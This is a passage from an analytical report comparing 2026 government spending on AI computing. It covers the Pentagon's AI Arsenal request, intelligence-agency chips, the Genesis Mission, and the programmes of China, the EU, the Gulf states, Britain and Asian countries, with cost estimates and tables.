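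Discretionary money comes from the annual appropriations bills, and mandatory money comes from other laws. The Pentagon wanted its mandatory money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Republicans used it in the previous budget cycle to give defence roughly $150 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary money and $350 billion through reconciliation. The $1.5 trillion total in many headlines also includes defence programmes in other departments, such as the Energy Department's work on nuclear weapons.

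Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said that mandatory funding suited one-time increases and gave the department more freedom over when to commit the money. But the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the department had obligated only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. At that pace, a $30 billion computing programme would have signed contracts for about $15 billion after its first year, and its working machines would be worth far less.

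### The Pentagon's AI Arsenal

The largest single request for computing was $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal. The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, has been buying AI chips in scattered clusters. In its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), the department proposed building hardened data centres at several sites, all secure enough for highly classified intelligence, and filling them with a first fleet of advanced chips and AI supercomputers.

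All $29.5 billion was mandatory funding. The ordinary budget also has a line for AI Arsenal, but the 2027 request there is zero. The programme therefore depended entirely on the reconciliation bill and made up about 8% of it.

The $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal was part of the $46 billion for a larger item called Sovereign AI Infrastructure, so adding the two figures counts AI Arsenal twice. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the other parts as $12.3 billion in operating money and $4.2 billion for equipment, both for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks.

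At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $29.5 billion would buy nearly 0.8 gigawatts of data centres, about two-fifths of what OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio of about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the Pentagon might have got 700,000. The number would probably be lower, because hardened buildings for secret work cost more than ordinary ones. But even 350,000 H100-equivalents in one place could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than nine days. The request could therefore have paid for frontier training if the Pentagon had wanted to use it that way.

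Most of the evidence suggests that the Defense Department wanted to run models that companies had already trained. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a department hurrying to use commercial models in battle management, threat detection and supply chains. An official told DefenseScoop that the new data centres would also support AI across the rest of the federal government. The wider $46 billion would pay for some facilities that contractors own and operate, regional centres near military commands, and computing in portable containers. Regional centres and containers make sense for people who need answers quickly and close by, but they would be poorly suited to a large training run, which works best with its chips in one place.

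One possible exception is the "strategic training core" that the department wrote the regional centres would support, without defining the term or giving an amount for it. This could mean training a large model from scratch, but adapting existing models to classified data, which takes far less computing, seems more likely because the rest of the request looks nothing like a frontier developer's budget. The Pentagon asked for $500 million for demonstration projects that would also build up its data, models and staff, and the same money had to cover work on cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. By comparison, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in six months. A further $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" is classified. That would cover several large training runs, so outsiders can't rule out some secret training,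 but it would not fund a frontier developer for a year.

The Pentagon also had no visible plan for replacing the chips. AI Arsenal would have come under a budget line for major equipment, and that whole line was projected to total only $1.2 billion for 2028 to 2031. The projections leave out mandatory money, so the department may have meant to ask for more later. Still, Hurst's case for one-time money applies much better to a building than to chips.

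### What Congress did with the request

The committees worked on the Pentagon's discretionary request and mostly did not take up the $350 billion. On 26 May the House Armed Services Committee published an authorisation bill that matched the discretionary request and left out the rest (MeriTalk, *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*). A month later the House Appropriations Committee approved its own defence bill by 34 votes to 27 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). The accompanying report called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". The appropriators also wanted more scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026).

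House Republicans started on a reconciliation bill in July, but their plan had only $60 billion for defence. Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the House adopted the bill's budget resolution by two votes and that the Senate held no vote before the November elections.

Senate appropriators could have saved AI Arsenal by moving it into the regular budget, as they did with other programmes. Their bill, published in November, moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into discretionary spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, lists $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, $5.7 billion for the F-35 and $5 billion for drones and defences against them. These total about $61 billion, leaving roughly $8 billion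 for everything else. Even all of that would have covered less than a third of the request for AI Arsenal.

President Trump urged Senate Republicans on 12 November to pass the full $350 billion defense package before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Some Pentagon officials were reportedly already working with the committees on a smaller budget (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said on 18 November that it was an open question whether the package had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). By the next day, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

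At the start of December, AI Arsenal was still only a request and had poor prospects. The government was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*. In principle, House and Senate negotiators could add some AI computing to a final defence bill. But stopgap laws continue only what Congress has already funded, so another extension would not fund a new programme like this one.

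The war with Iran has probably made AI Arsenal harder to fund, whereas war helped the Manhattan Project get its money. The Iran war used up munitions faster than the Pentagon had planned for, and Rogers said that any smaller bill would have to fill "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created". In June the White House sent Congress an emergency request for $87.6 billion, including $21 billion to replace munitions. The request had no dedicated money for AI software, which Lackey (2026) criticized in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey works for a company that sells such software, so the criticism is self-interested, but it fits the Senate appropriators' decision to fund missiles in response to a shortage.

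This is only moderate evidence against the second premise. The administration asked for 0.14% of GDP for AI computing in a single year, without an AI emergency to justify it. The appropriators objected mainly to how it wanted to raise the money, and they said little in their published objections about whether the military needs the chips. A crisis that made computing look as urgent as missiles might change their priorities. But when they chose which requests to rescue in 2026, they put weapons first.

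Without reconciliation funds, the Pentagon "won't be able to buy as much or move as fast," said its technology chief, Emil Michael, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. It can still rent computing power. The cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos are setting up a classified AI cloud for defence and intelligence customers, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. The companies raise the capital and the government pays for what it uses, so the government needs a much smaller appropriation at the start.

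### Chips for the intelligence agencies

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a classified request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies. The approval meant only that the administration was willing to ask for the money, which Congress had yet to authorise. Some coverage treated the spending as settled. Cybersecitalia's *Intelligence Usa, 9 miliardi di dollari a NSA e CIA*, an Italian account of the report, said near the top that the government would invest the money and mentioned only later that Congress still had to authorise it.

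The purpose of this spending is clearer than that of AI Arsenal. The agencies keep their classified networks physically separate from the public internet, so they can't simply log in to a company's data centre. A shortage of advanced chips on those networks kept them from testing or using the newest versions of models such as ChatGPT. They wanted Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. Key4biz's *Chip AI, la Casa Bianca prepara 9 miliardi per l'intelligence* repeats the New York Times' warning that the agencies would wait a long time even if Congress approved the money at once, because Amazon and other suppliers would first have to build suitable classified facilities.

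This money pays for using AI models that companies have already paid to train. The NSA, for example, was using Mythos, an advanced model from Anthropic, and the White House let the agency continue even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a possible supply-chain risk. Mythos runs better on the new chips but also works on older ones.

Only $800 million of the $9 billion had an identified source at the time, and the administration was moving that amount from other parts of the budget to get computing sooner. Congress decides on much of the intelligence budget in a classified annex to the defence appropriations bill, so it could approve or reject the rest without public notice. Some of the $9 billion might also overlap with AI Arsenal, which would have built the same sort of secure data centre and served agencies outside the Pentagon.

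The intelligence agencies' whole request is only a little more than the $7 billion cost of the hardware in xAI's Colossus. Amazon, which already runs most of the government's classified AI models on its cloud, announced a $50 billion plan in 2025 to expand its services for US government customers. That is more than five times the agencies' request, and Amazon expects to earn the money back in fees.

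The government could have a secret training programme, and a small one could fit in the intelligence budget. A programme at 0.4% of GDP would cost about $130 billion a year, roughly as much as the entire intelligence budget in recent years, and its suppliers and neighbours would notice the chips and power lines.

### The Genesis Mission and the Energy Department's supercomputers

The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to apply AI to scientific research. The Vanguard USA, drawing on a White House fact sheet, reported that in July 2026 the White House expanded the programme to more than 15 agencies and announced a $5 billion federal commitment to a set of challenges in energy, health, space and other fields.

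The "commitment" could be money that Congress has already appropriated and agencies will now direct to these challenges, or money that the administration hopes to get later. The word doesn't correspond to a stage in the budget process. The White House gave no separate figure for computing, which will take only part of the $5 billion because scientists also need laboratories, instruments and staff. The full $5 billion would cover a tenth of OpenAI's expected compute bill for 2026.

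On 8 October the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged another $2.4 billion to the mission. The pledges are computing credits and software tools from the companies, not cash or public spending. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The White House did not explain how the companies had valued their credits. Credits valued at a company's normal rates may cost it much less to supply.

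The White House also gave no delivery period for the pledges as a whole. Nvidia's runs over five years (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*). If the others do too, the total is $480 million a year. At the 2026 rental price of about $2.60 an hour each, that would rent around 21,000 H100-equivalents continuously, a tenth of what Colossus had in March 2025. This is an overestimate, because some of the pledges are for software and Nvidia's also covers quantum computing. The pledges also move money from AI companies to government science, while the argument about timelines depends on government money going to AI companies.

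Among public machines, the Energy Department's supercomputers are the best candidates for training large models. Its laboratories have long run the government's fastest computers, including Summit. In 2025 the department joined with Nvidia to build Solstice, its largest scientific supercomputer yet, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Lilly reports that Nvidia is supporting seven more systems at Argonne and Los Alamos. Solstice is planned to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each can do the work of about 2.5 H100s, so Solstice would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, more than Colossus had in March 2025 and about a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year.

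Nvidia has said researchers will use Solstice to train new models for open science, so it is an exception to the rule that public money buys computing for other purposes. Many research groups would have to share it, though. Companies are also contributing to its cost, so taxpayers are spending less than its size suggests.

### The sums compared

If Congress had approved the full $46 billion for the military and $9 billion for the intelligence agencies, and the $5 billion for science were all new money for computing, the total would be $60 billion, or 0.18% of GDP. That is less than half of the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, but close to its yearly average of 0.2%. It is also only slightly more than the $50 billion OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026, and little of the government's money would go to frontier training.

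The table treats each amount as if it were all spent in one year, so it overstates the shares for spending spread over more than one year. It assumes industry capital spending of $1 trillion a year and US GDP of $33 trillion. The GDP figure is implied by the Senate appropriators' statement that their $1.07 trillion bill equals 3.22% of GDP.

| Programme | Amount | Status | Purpose | Share of GDP | Share of industry's yearly capital spending |
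|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | Requested April 2026; unfunded in late November | Secure data centres and chips, mainly for defence | 0.09% | 3% |
| Rest of Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $16.5 billion | Requested April 2026; unfunded in late November | Operating costs and equipment for military AI computing | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| Intelligence agencies' chips | $9 billion | White House approved the request by May 2026; no public record of an appropriation | Running commercial models on classified networks | 0.03% | 0.9% |
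| Genesis Mission, federal commitment | $5 billion | Announced July 2026 | Scientific research, including an unstated amount of computing | 0.02% | 0.5% at most |
| Genesis Mission, company pledges | $2.4 billion | Pledged October 2026, in credits and tools | Computing and software for scientists | 0.01% | 0.2% |

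## What other governments spend on AI computing

Congress has not funded the Pentagon's request for AI computing, so other countries might offer the best evidence for the second premise, that a government would choose to pay for AI at megaproject scale. China comes closest to doing so, with officials drafting a data centre plan that would cost about 0.3% of GDP a year, a larger share than the United States averaged on Apollo. But the centres are mainly for running AI models across the economy, and companies train China's best models. The European Union and Britain plan to spend about 0.01% of GDP a year or less. The Gulf states have invested far more relative to their size, and some of their money reaches frontier developers, but they expect to earn it back.

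### Public spending, state-directed investment and sovereign wealth

Totals for "government investment in AI" often combine three kinds of money. Public spending is budget money that the state uses to buy chips, buildings or computing time. State-directed investment comes from state banks, state-owned companies or guidance funds, which governments set up to steer capital into industries they favour. The government influences where this money goes, but the banks expect repayment and the companies expect customers. Sovereign wealth investment comes from funds that manage a state's savings, often from oil, by buying assets anywhere in the world to earn a return.

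A government that spends $1 billion on chips owns the chips. If its sovereign fund spends the same amount on shares in an American developer, the state gets a financial stake, but the developer decides how to use the money. A state-owned telecoms company might have built a data centre because its customers needed it, without any instruction from the government.

Estimates of corporate AI investment can include spending by state-controlled companies. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites an estimate that Chinese companies would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. That figure covers private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent as well as the three big telecoms operators, which the state controls.

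### China

*China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (Bloomberg Law, June 2026) reported that Chinese government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Most of the money would come from government debt, including very long-term bonds, and from state funds for strategic industries, with bank loans and private capital supplying the rest, according to Bloomberg. The plan was still in early discussions.

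China's programme would cost $59 billion a year, about 0.3% of the country's GDP. If it goes ahead in that form, it would be the largest state-led computing programme on record. It combines public spending with state-directed investment, and nobody outside the government knows the proportions.

In July, a spokesperson for China's planning agency said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, mostly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The smaller figure of 2 trillion yuan excludes private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, as Capacity's *China plans $295bn AI investment* notes, so it is probably part of the 4 trillion and shouldn't be added to it.

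If so, the state would direct roughly half of the investment. A cruder calculation for 2025 gives a lower share. Bank of America expected AI capital spending in China to reach 700 billion yuan that year, according to Enki AI's *China AI Data Center Expansion*, which cites Reuters. Subtracting companies' 490 billion yuan leaves 210 billion, or 30%, for the government. The two estimates may define AI spending differently, but the true share was probably higher because spending by the state-owned telecoms operators should count as government spending. A range of 30% to 50% seems reasonable. In the United States, the federal government's share is close to zero.

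The state may matter more in China because private companies there have less to spend. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% to 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, while its profit fell 75%, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The company then sold about $10 billion of new shares to keep investing. At that quarter's rate, Alibaba alone would spend about 270 billion yuan a year, and the state plan would add 400 billion. State-linked funds have also become more important in Chinese venture capital, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026).

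These totals exclude the subsidies and other incentives, including cheaper electricity, that local governments offer data centres. The national plan puts much of the new capacity in regions with plenty of wind and solar power, such as Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $59 billion a year would buy about 1.6 gigawatts, and more at China's lower costs. But Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would have to provide at least 80% of the technology, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, and their chips are slower than Nvidia's best.

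The money could certainly pay for frontier training, but whether the machines would suit it depends on how the state arranges them. At the end of September 2026, China's AI computing capacity was 2,592 exaFLOP per second, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). If officials measure capacity at the numerical precision usually used for training, that is about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI alone nine months earlier. China had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. A centre with exactly 10,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, would need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

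Linking centres together could get around this. Liu Yunjie, a senior Chinese network scientist, cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training at one site, according to Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. Liu was arguing for more spending on such networks, and a test doesn't show that the method works for months at full scale. Still, the results suggest that a scattered national network could be more useful for training than it looks.

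Frontier training doesn't seem to be the main purpose of China's spending. The vice-president of a Chinese industry research centre, quoted by 24 часа, expects that running finished models will take up 85% of AI computing capacity by 2030. The same forecast has total capacity reaching nearly 10,000 exaFLOP per second by then, which implies growth of less than 40% a year, compared with 146% in the past year. A state racing to the frontier would be unlikely to plan such a sharp slowdown. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that the government wants to get more out of existing hardware by sending work to underused data centres and stopping local officials from wasting money on badly planned ones. President Xi Jinping warned against "disorderly expansion" in October.

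The Chinese plan is therefore fairly good evidence that a state will spend close to megaproject sums on AI computing without a war, but much weaker evidence that a state will spend that much on training.

### The European Union's gigafactories

The European Union says it wants to train frontier models. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that would train and run advanced models. The announced total is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion is public money. The Commission originally planned €20 billion of public money, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*.

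The public money won't pay for construction directly. The EU and 18 member states will buy computing time from the finished centres, so that the companies building them have a guaranteed first customer, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the maximum EU contribution for each project:

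| | Number of projects | First phase | Second phase | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gigafactories | up to 4 | €100 million each | €400 million each | €2 billion |
| Larger gigafactories | up to 3 | €200 million each | €800 million each | €3 billion |

Member states must at least match these amounts, bringing the total to €10 billion. The first phase needs only €1 billion from the EU, which is about all that *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes as committed. Most of the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

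National governments' half of the funding also falls short. By the end of July, 18 governments had pledged a total of about €3 billion and nine had pledged nothing, according to a Politico report cited in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment.

No bids for the EU's AI gigafactories had arrived by late October, when the organisers moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). They have since moved it to 30 December for the larger centres (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*) and to 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called the delay "very regrettable" and said that member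 states had asked for it so they could arrange financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The Commission had expected four or five candidates and 77 came forward in 2025, so the problem isn't a lack of interest. Turning an expression of interest into a bid is harder, because private investors must put up at least 65% of the cost.

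If companies build the gigafactories, the larger ones could train a model of today's frontier size. The larger centres would each have 40,000 to 100,000 advanced chips and the smaller ones 25,000 to 75,000, according to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. A centre with 100,000 chips like Nvidia's Blackwell would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents and could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days.

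But a developer would first need a whole centre to itself, and the EU wants to share the computing time among start-ups, established companies, universities and public bodies. The centres would open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and all seven together would have about 600,000 chips at full size. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a single private site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has 550,000. Some legislators and experts doubt that Europe should compete on size at all and would prefer models for particular industries, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. The current budget supports their view, because about €10 billion spread over seven sites and most of a decade can pay for many useful smaller models but can't keep one developer at the frontier.

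### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That is about 10% of its GDP each year, but the Emirates mostly exchanged savings from decades of oil exports for other assets, which they can sell again. This makes it misleading to compare their spending with the Manhattan Project, which took a share of GDP one twenty-fifth as large at its peak but used up part of what Americans produced that year.

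State money reaches frontier developers directly mainly through Gulf funds. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. The developers can spend this money on training runs. But $3 billion would cover only about three weeks of OpenAI's expected compute bill, and the Gulf funds usually invest alongside private investors who might otherwise have bought the same shares.

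The Gulf states also want to host data centres, and can offer land, cheap energy and long-term investment. The Emirates have agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI. The campus would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's figure for the cost per gigawatt. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN plans to spend more than $100 billion on 2.2 gigawatts. Either plan would be large enough for a frontier developer, since OpenAI was renting 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

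But neither country would control what the chips do. Both plans need American chips, and to get them the Emirates had to accept US export conditions and limits on working with China. The Emirates train their own models, the Falcon family, which anyone can download. But all fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China, according to the Center for New American Security's *Sovereign AI Index*, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. For a Gulf government that wants income after oil and influence in Washington, a stake in OpenAI and a data centre full of its servers may be worth more than a lower-ranked national model.

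### The United Kingdom

Britain is almost certainly funding two separate public supercomputer projects at £750 million each. Verdict reports that in June 2026 the government announced a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which includes £750 million for a national AI supercomputer due to start work in 2030. The government also said it would soon invite bids for a £750 million national supercomputing service at the University of Edinburgh. The hardware plan does not appear to include the Edinburgh service, because its other items (support for chip companies, skills, a test laboratory and an investment fund) come to about £335 million, which brings the total with the AI supercomputer to almost exactly £1.1 billion. The hardware plan and the Edinburgh service together come to £1.85 billion, or about $2.5 billion.

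At the price xAI paid for Colossus, £750 million would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days if nobody else used them. Prices will fall, and by 2030 the same money might buy three times as much computing power, but frontier training runs will have grown much more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), a paper on how states could govern and develop frontier AI together, cites forecasts that runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by 2030. Even with three times the computing power, the British machine would take most of a century to finish a run of that size.

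The British government wants the AI supercomputer to combine several kinds of chip, preferably including British designs, and has set aside £400 million of the money for next-generation chips. This is mainly a way to give British chip companies a first large customer, and the government isn't trying to compete with OpenAI. The Edinburgh machine is for research and public services, which also need computing for subjects such as weather and materials, which have little to do with large AI models.

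### Japan, South Korea and India

South Korea is the most ambitious of the three. Its 2026 budget allocates about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) to AI, three times as much as the year before. That is nearly 0.4% of GDP, but only part of it buys chips, and the rest goes to everything from robots to training courses. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply the country with 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. The government also runs a contest in which Korean companies train large models on chips that it helps pay for, and it drops the weaker teams along the way. The goal is for these models to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. South Korea is therefore spending public money on something close to frontier training, though with budgets far below those of the American developers.

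Japan's economy ministry has about 390 billion yen ($2.5 billion) in its 2026 budget for domestic AI models, data and robotics. It spends more than that on chip factories. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's approach as targeted fallback capability within global supply chains, which would give it something to use if foreign suppliers cut it off. They also report that, in the *Sovereign AI Index*, Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for over two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment worldwide. Japan's budget is too small to explain that share, so the index probably counts company investment as well.

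In 2024, India's government approved about $1.25 billion for AI over five years, much of it to let start-ups and researchers rent chips below the market price. It supports models such as Sarvam, which schools and health services can use in Indian languages. This is a sensible aim for the money and doesn't require a frontier model.

### Should a middle-sized country try?

Until 2026 the case for a national frontier model was mostly about prestige and jobs. It became much stronger in June, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A country that relies on such models to defend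 its power grid or banks against hackers has good reason to worry about another order like this.

Governments have paid to avoid this kind of dependence before. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation satellites. Europe did so despite being a US ally. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is also affordable, at under $200 million, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods alone halve the compute needed about every eight months.

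A frontier model falls behind within months, whereas a navigation satellite works for more than a decade. Falling costs help a country build a model as good as last year's best, but the leading developers benefit from the same improvements and also spend more. The final training run is also only a small part of a developer's spending, and experienced researchers are scarce.

Britain would struggle to keep up with a frontier developer even if it spent the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%. That would be about $17 billion a year, over 30 times what it currently plans to spend. It would have exceeded Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, which ran at $12 billion a year. But Anthropic's total compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. If two-thirds of that went to the same uses, as in the first half, its yearly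 rate for them was about $26 billion.

Another weakness of the security argument is that the chips come from the same country as the models. About 70% of the national projects in the *Sovereign AI Index* have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that trains its own model on Nvidia chips is safe from an order like the one in June at least until it needs new chips.

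Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries own enough computing to run good models themselves, which costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are now close enough to the frontier to be useful, but most come from Chinese companies, and China could stop releasing them. A country that worries about relying on both American and Chinese suppliers might reasonably pay for the ability to train a model a year or so behind the leaders, and South Korea seems to be doing roughly that. It makes little sense for a country of South Korea's size to try to lead on its own.

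This spending would also do almost nothing to make very capable AI arrive sooner, because the country would be repeating what others had already done.

### A joint project among allies

Several countries together might do better. Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies share the cost of very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a closer model because AI has military uses. Allies that paid more into that programme got more of the technology and earlier deliveries.

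The argument for sharing depends on how fast costs grow. Belfield estimates them by model generation, in 2023 dollars:

| Generation | One training run | The cluster to run it on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million |
| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
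| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | over $1 trillion |

The later rows are predictions made in 2024. The names stand for steps in cost, so they may not match the products OpenAI has sold under those names. A cluster costs about ten times as much as one run because it can be used for many runs.

The five biggest technology companies are on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026, so together they could already pay for a cluster in the GPT-7 row. Cost alone would not force governments to step in until around GPT-8, if costs ever get that high. Belfield had expected companies to struggle to pay for clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and described such a purchase as "betting the company". That looked plausible when a very large company might invest $20 billion or $30 billion a year.

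Belfield puts the F-35's initial research and development cost at $400 billion, similar to the cost of a cluster for 10²⁹ FLOP. But that figure is closer to the cost of the whole US purchase, including more than 2,000 aircraft. Development cost a small fraction of that, and the United States paid for most of the development. The F-35 is therefore a weaker precedent for allies sharing a huge bill before they have anything to use.

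Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on criteria other than cost. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project for security, since more people in more countries would have access, and last for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and others could reasonably disagree. For example, the Chinese government might find an allied project that excludes China just as threatening as an American one.

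US allies have some bargaining power. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have spare electricity. Belfield suggests that the allies could threaten to start a project without the United States if it shut them out. They could afford one, since the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have a combined GDP of about $37 trillion, and 0.4% of that is nearly $150 billion a year, more than the same share of US GDP. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, which Belfield concedes makes the threat hard to believe.

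The gigafactories are the closest thing to a test of pooled funding, and the results so far are poor. Eighteen countries that already share a budget, a market and a court have pledged a total of €3 billion over about a decade, and most want a centre in their own country. A wider group without those shared institutions would probably find it harder to put $150 billion a year into one place, unless something frightened its members much more than the June order did.

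### The programmes compared

The table converts each programme to dollars at approximate 2026 exchange rates and uses rounded GDP estimates. The rows for China and the Gulf are mostly investments that should earn a return, so they aren't directly comparable with the other countries' budgets.

| Programme | Kind of money | Amount and period | Share of GDP per year | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
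| China, data centre plan | Public and state-directed | $295 billion over five years | 0.3% | Draft |
| EU gigafactories | Public | Up to $12 billion, 2027 to about 2034 | under 0.01% | Bidding open; most of the money not yet committed |
| United Arab Emirates | Mostly sovereign wealth | $148 billion since early 2024 | about 10% | Reported as invested, at home and abroad |
| Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN | Sovereign wealth and partners | Over $100 billion, period unclear | 8% if spent in one year | Planned |
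| United Kingdom, both supercomputers and hardware plan | Public | $2.5 billion to 2030 | 0.01% | Announced |
| South Korea, all AI programmes | Public | $7 billion in 2026 | 0.4% | In the 2026 budget |
| Japan, AI models, data and robotics | Public | $2.5 billion in fiscal 2026 | 0.06% | In the 2026 budget |
| India, national AI programme | Public | $1.25 billion over five years | under 0.01% | Approved in 2024 |

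## How a state can finance AI without paying for it outright

Governments can enlarge private AI budgets without buying computing themselves, by lending to companies, guaranteeing their debts, buying their shares, cutting their taxes or promising to buy what they produce. For example, a federal guarantee on a $100 billion data-centre loan might save the borrower $4 billion a year in interest, while the federal budget would record a one-time cost of about $8 billion. The US government had announced no such guarantee for an AI developer by early December 2026. Its loans went to electricity companies, and its largest stake in the chip industry was in Intel, which makes few of the chips used for AI training. Tax relief on equipment is probably worth more to the AI industry than these loans or the Intel stake.

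### Who bears the loss

Loans and guarantees expose taxpayers to nearly the same risk. With a loan, the government provides the money and loses whatever the borrower fails to repay. With a guarantee, private lenders provide the money and the government repays them if the borrower can't.

The US budget treats direct loans and loan guarantees alike under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990. It records only the credit subsidy, which is the loss that officials expect over the life of the loan, in present value and after fees and recoveries. Congress has to appropriate only this amount. The Treasury still borrows the full amount of a direct loan, so federal debt rises by more than the recorded cost.

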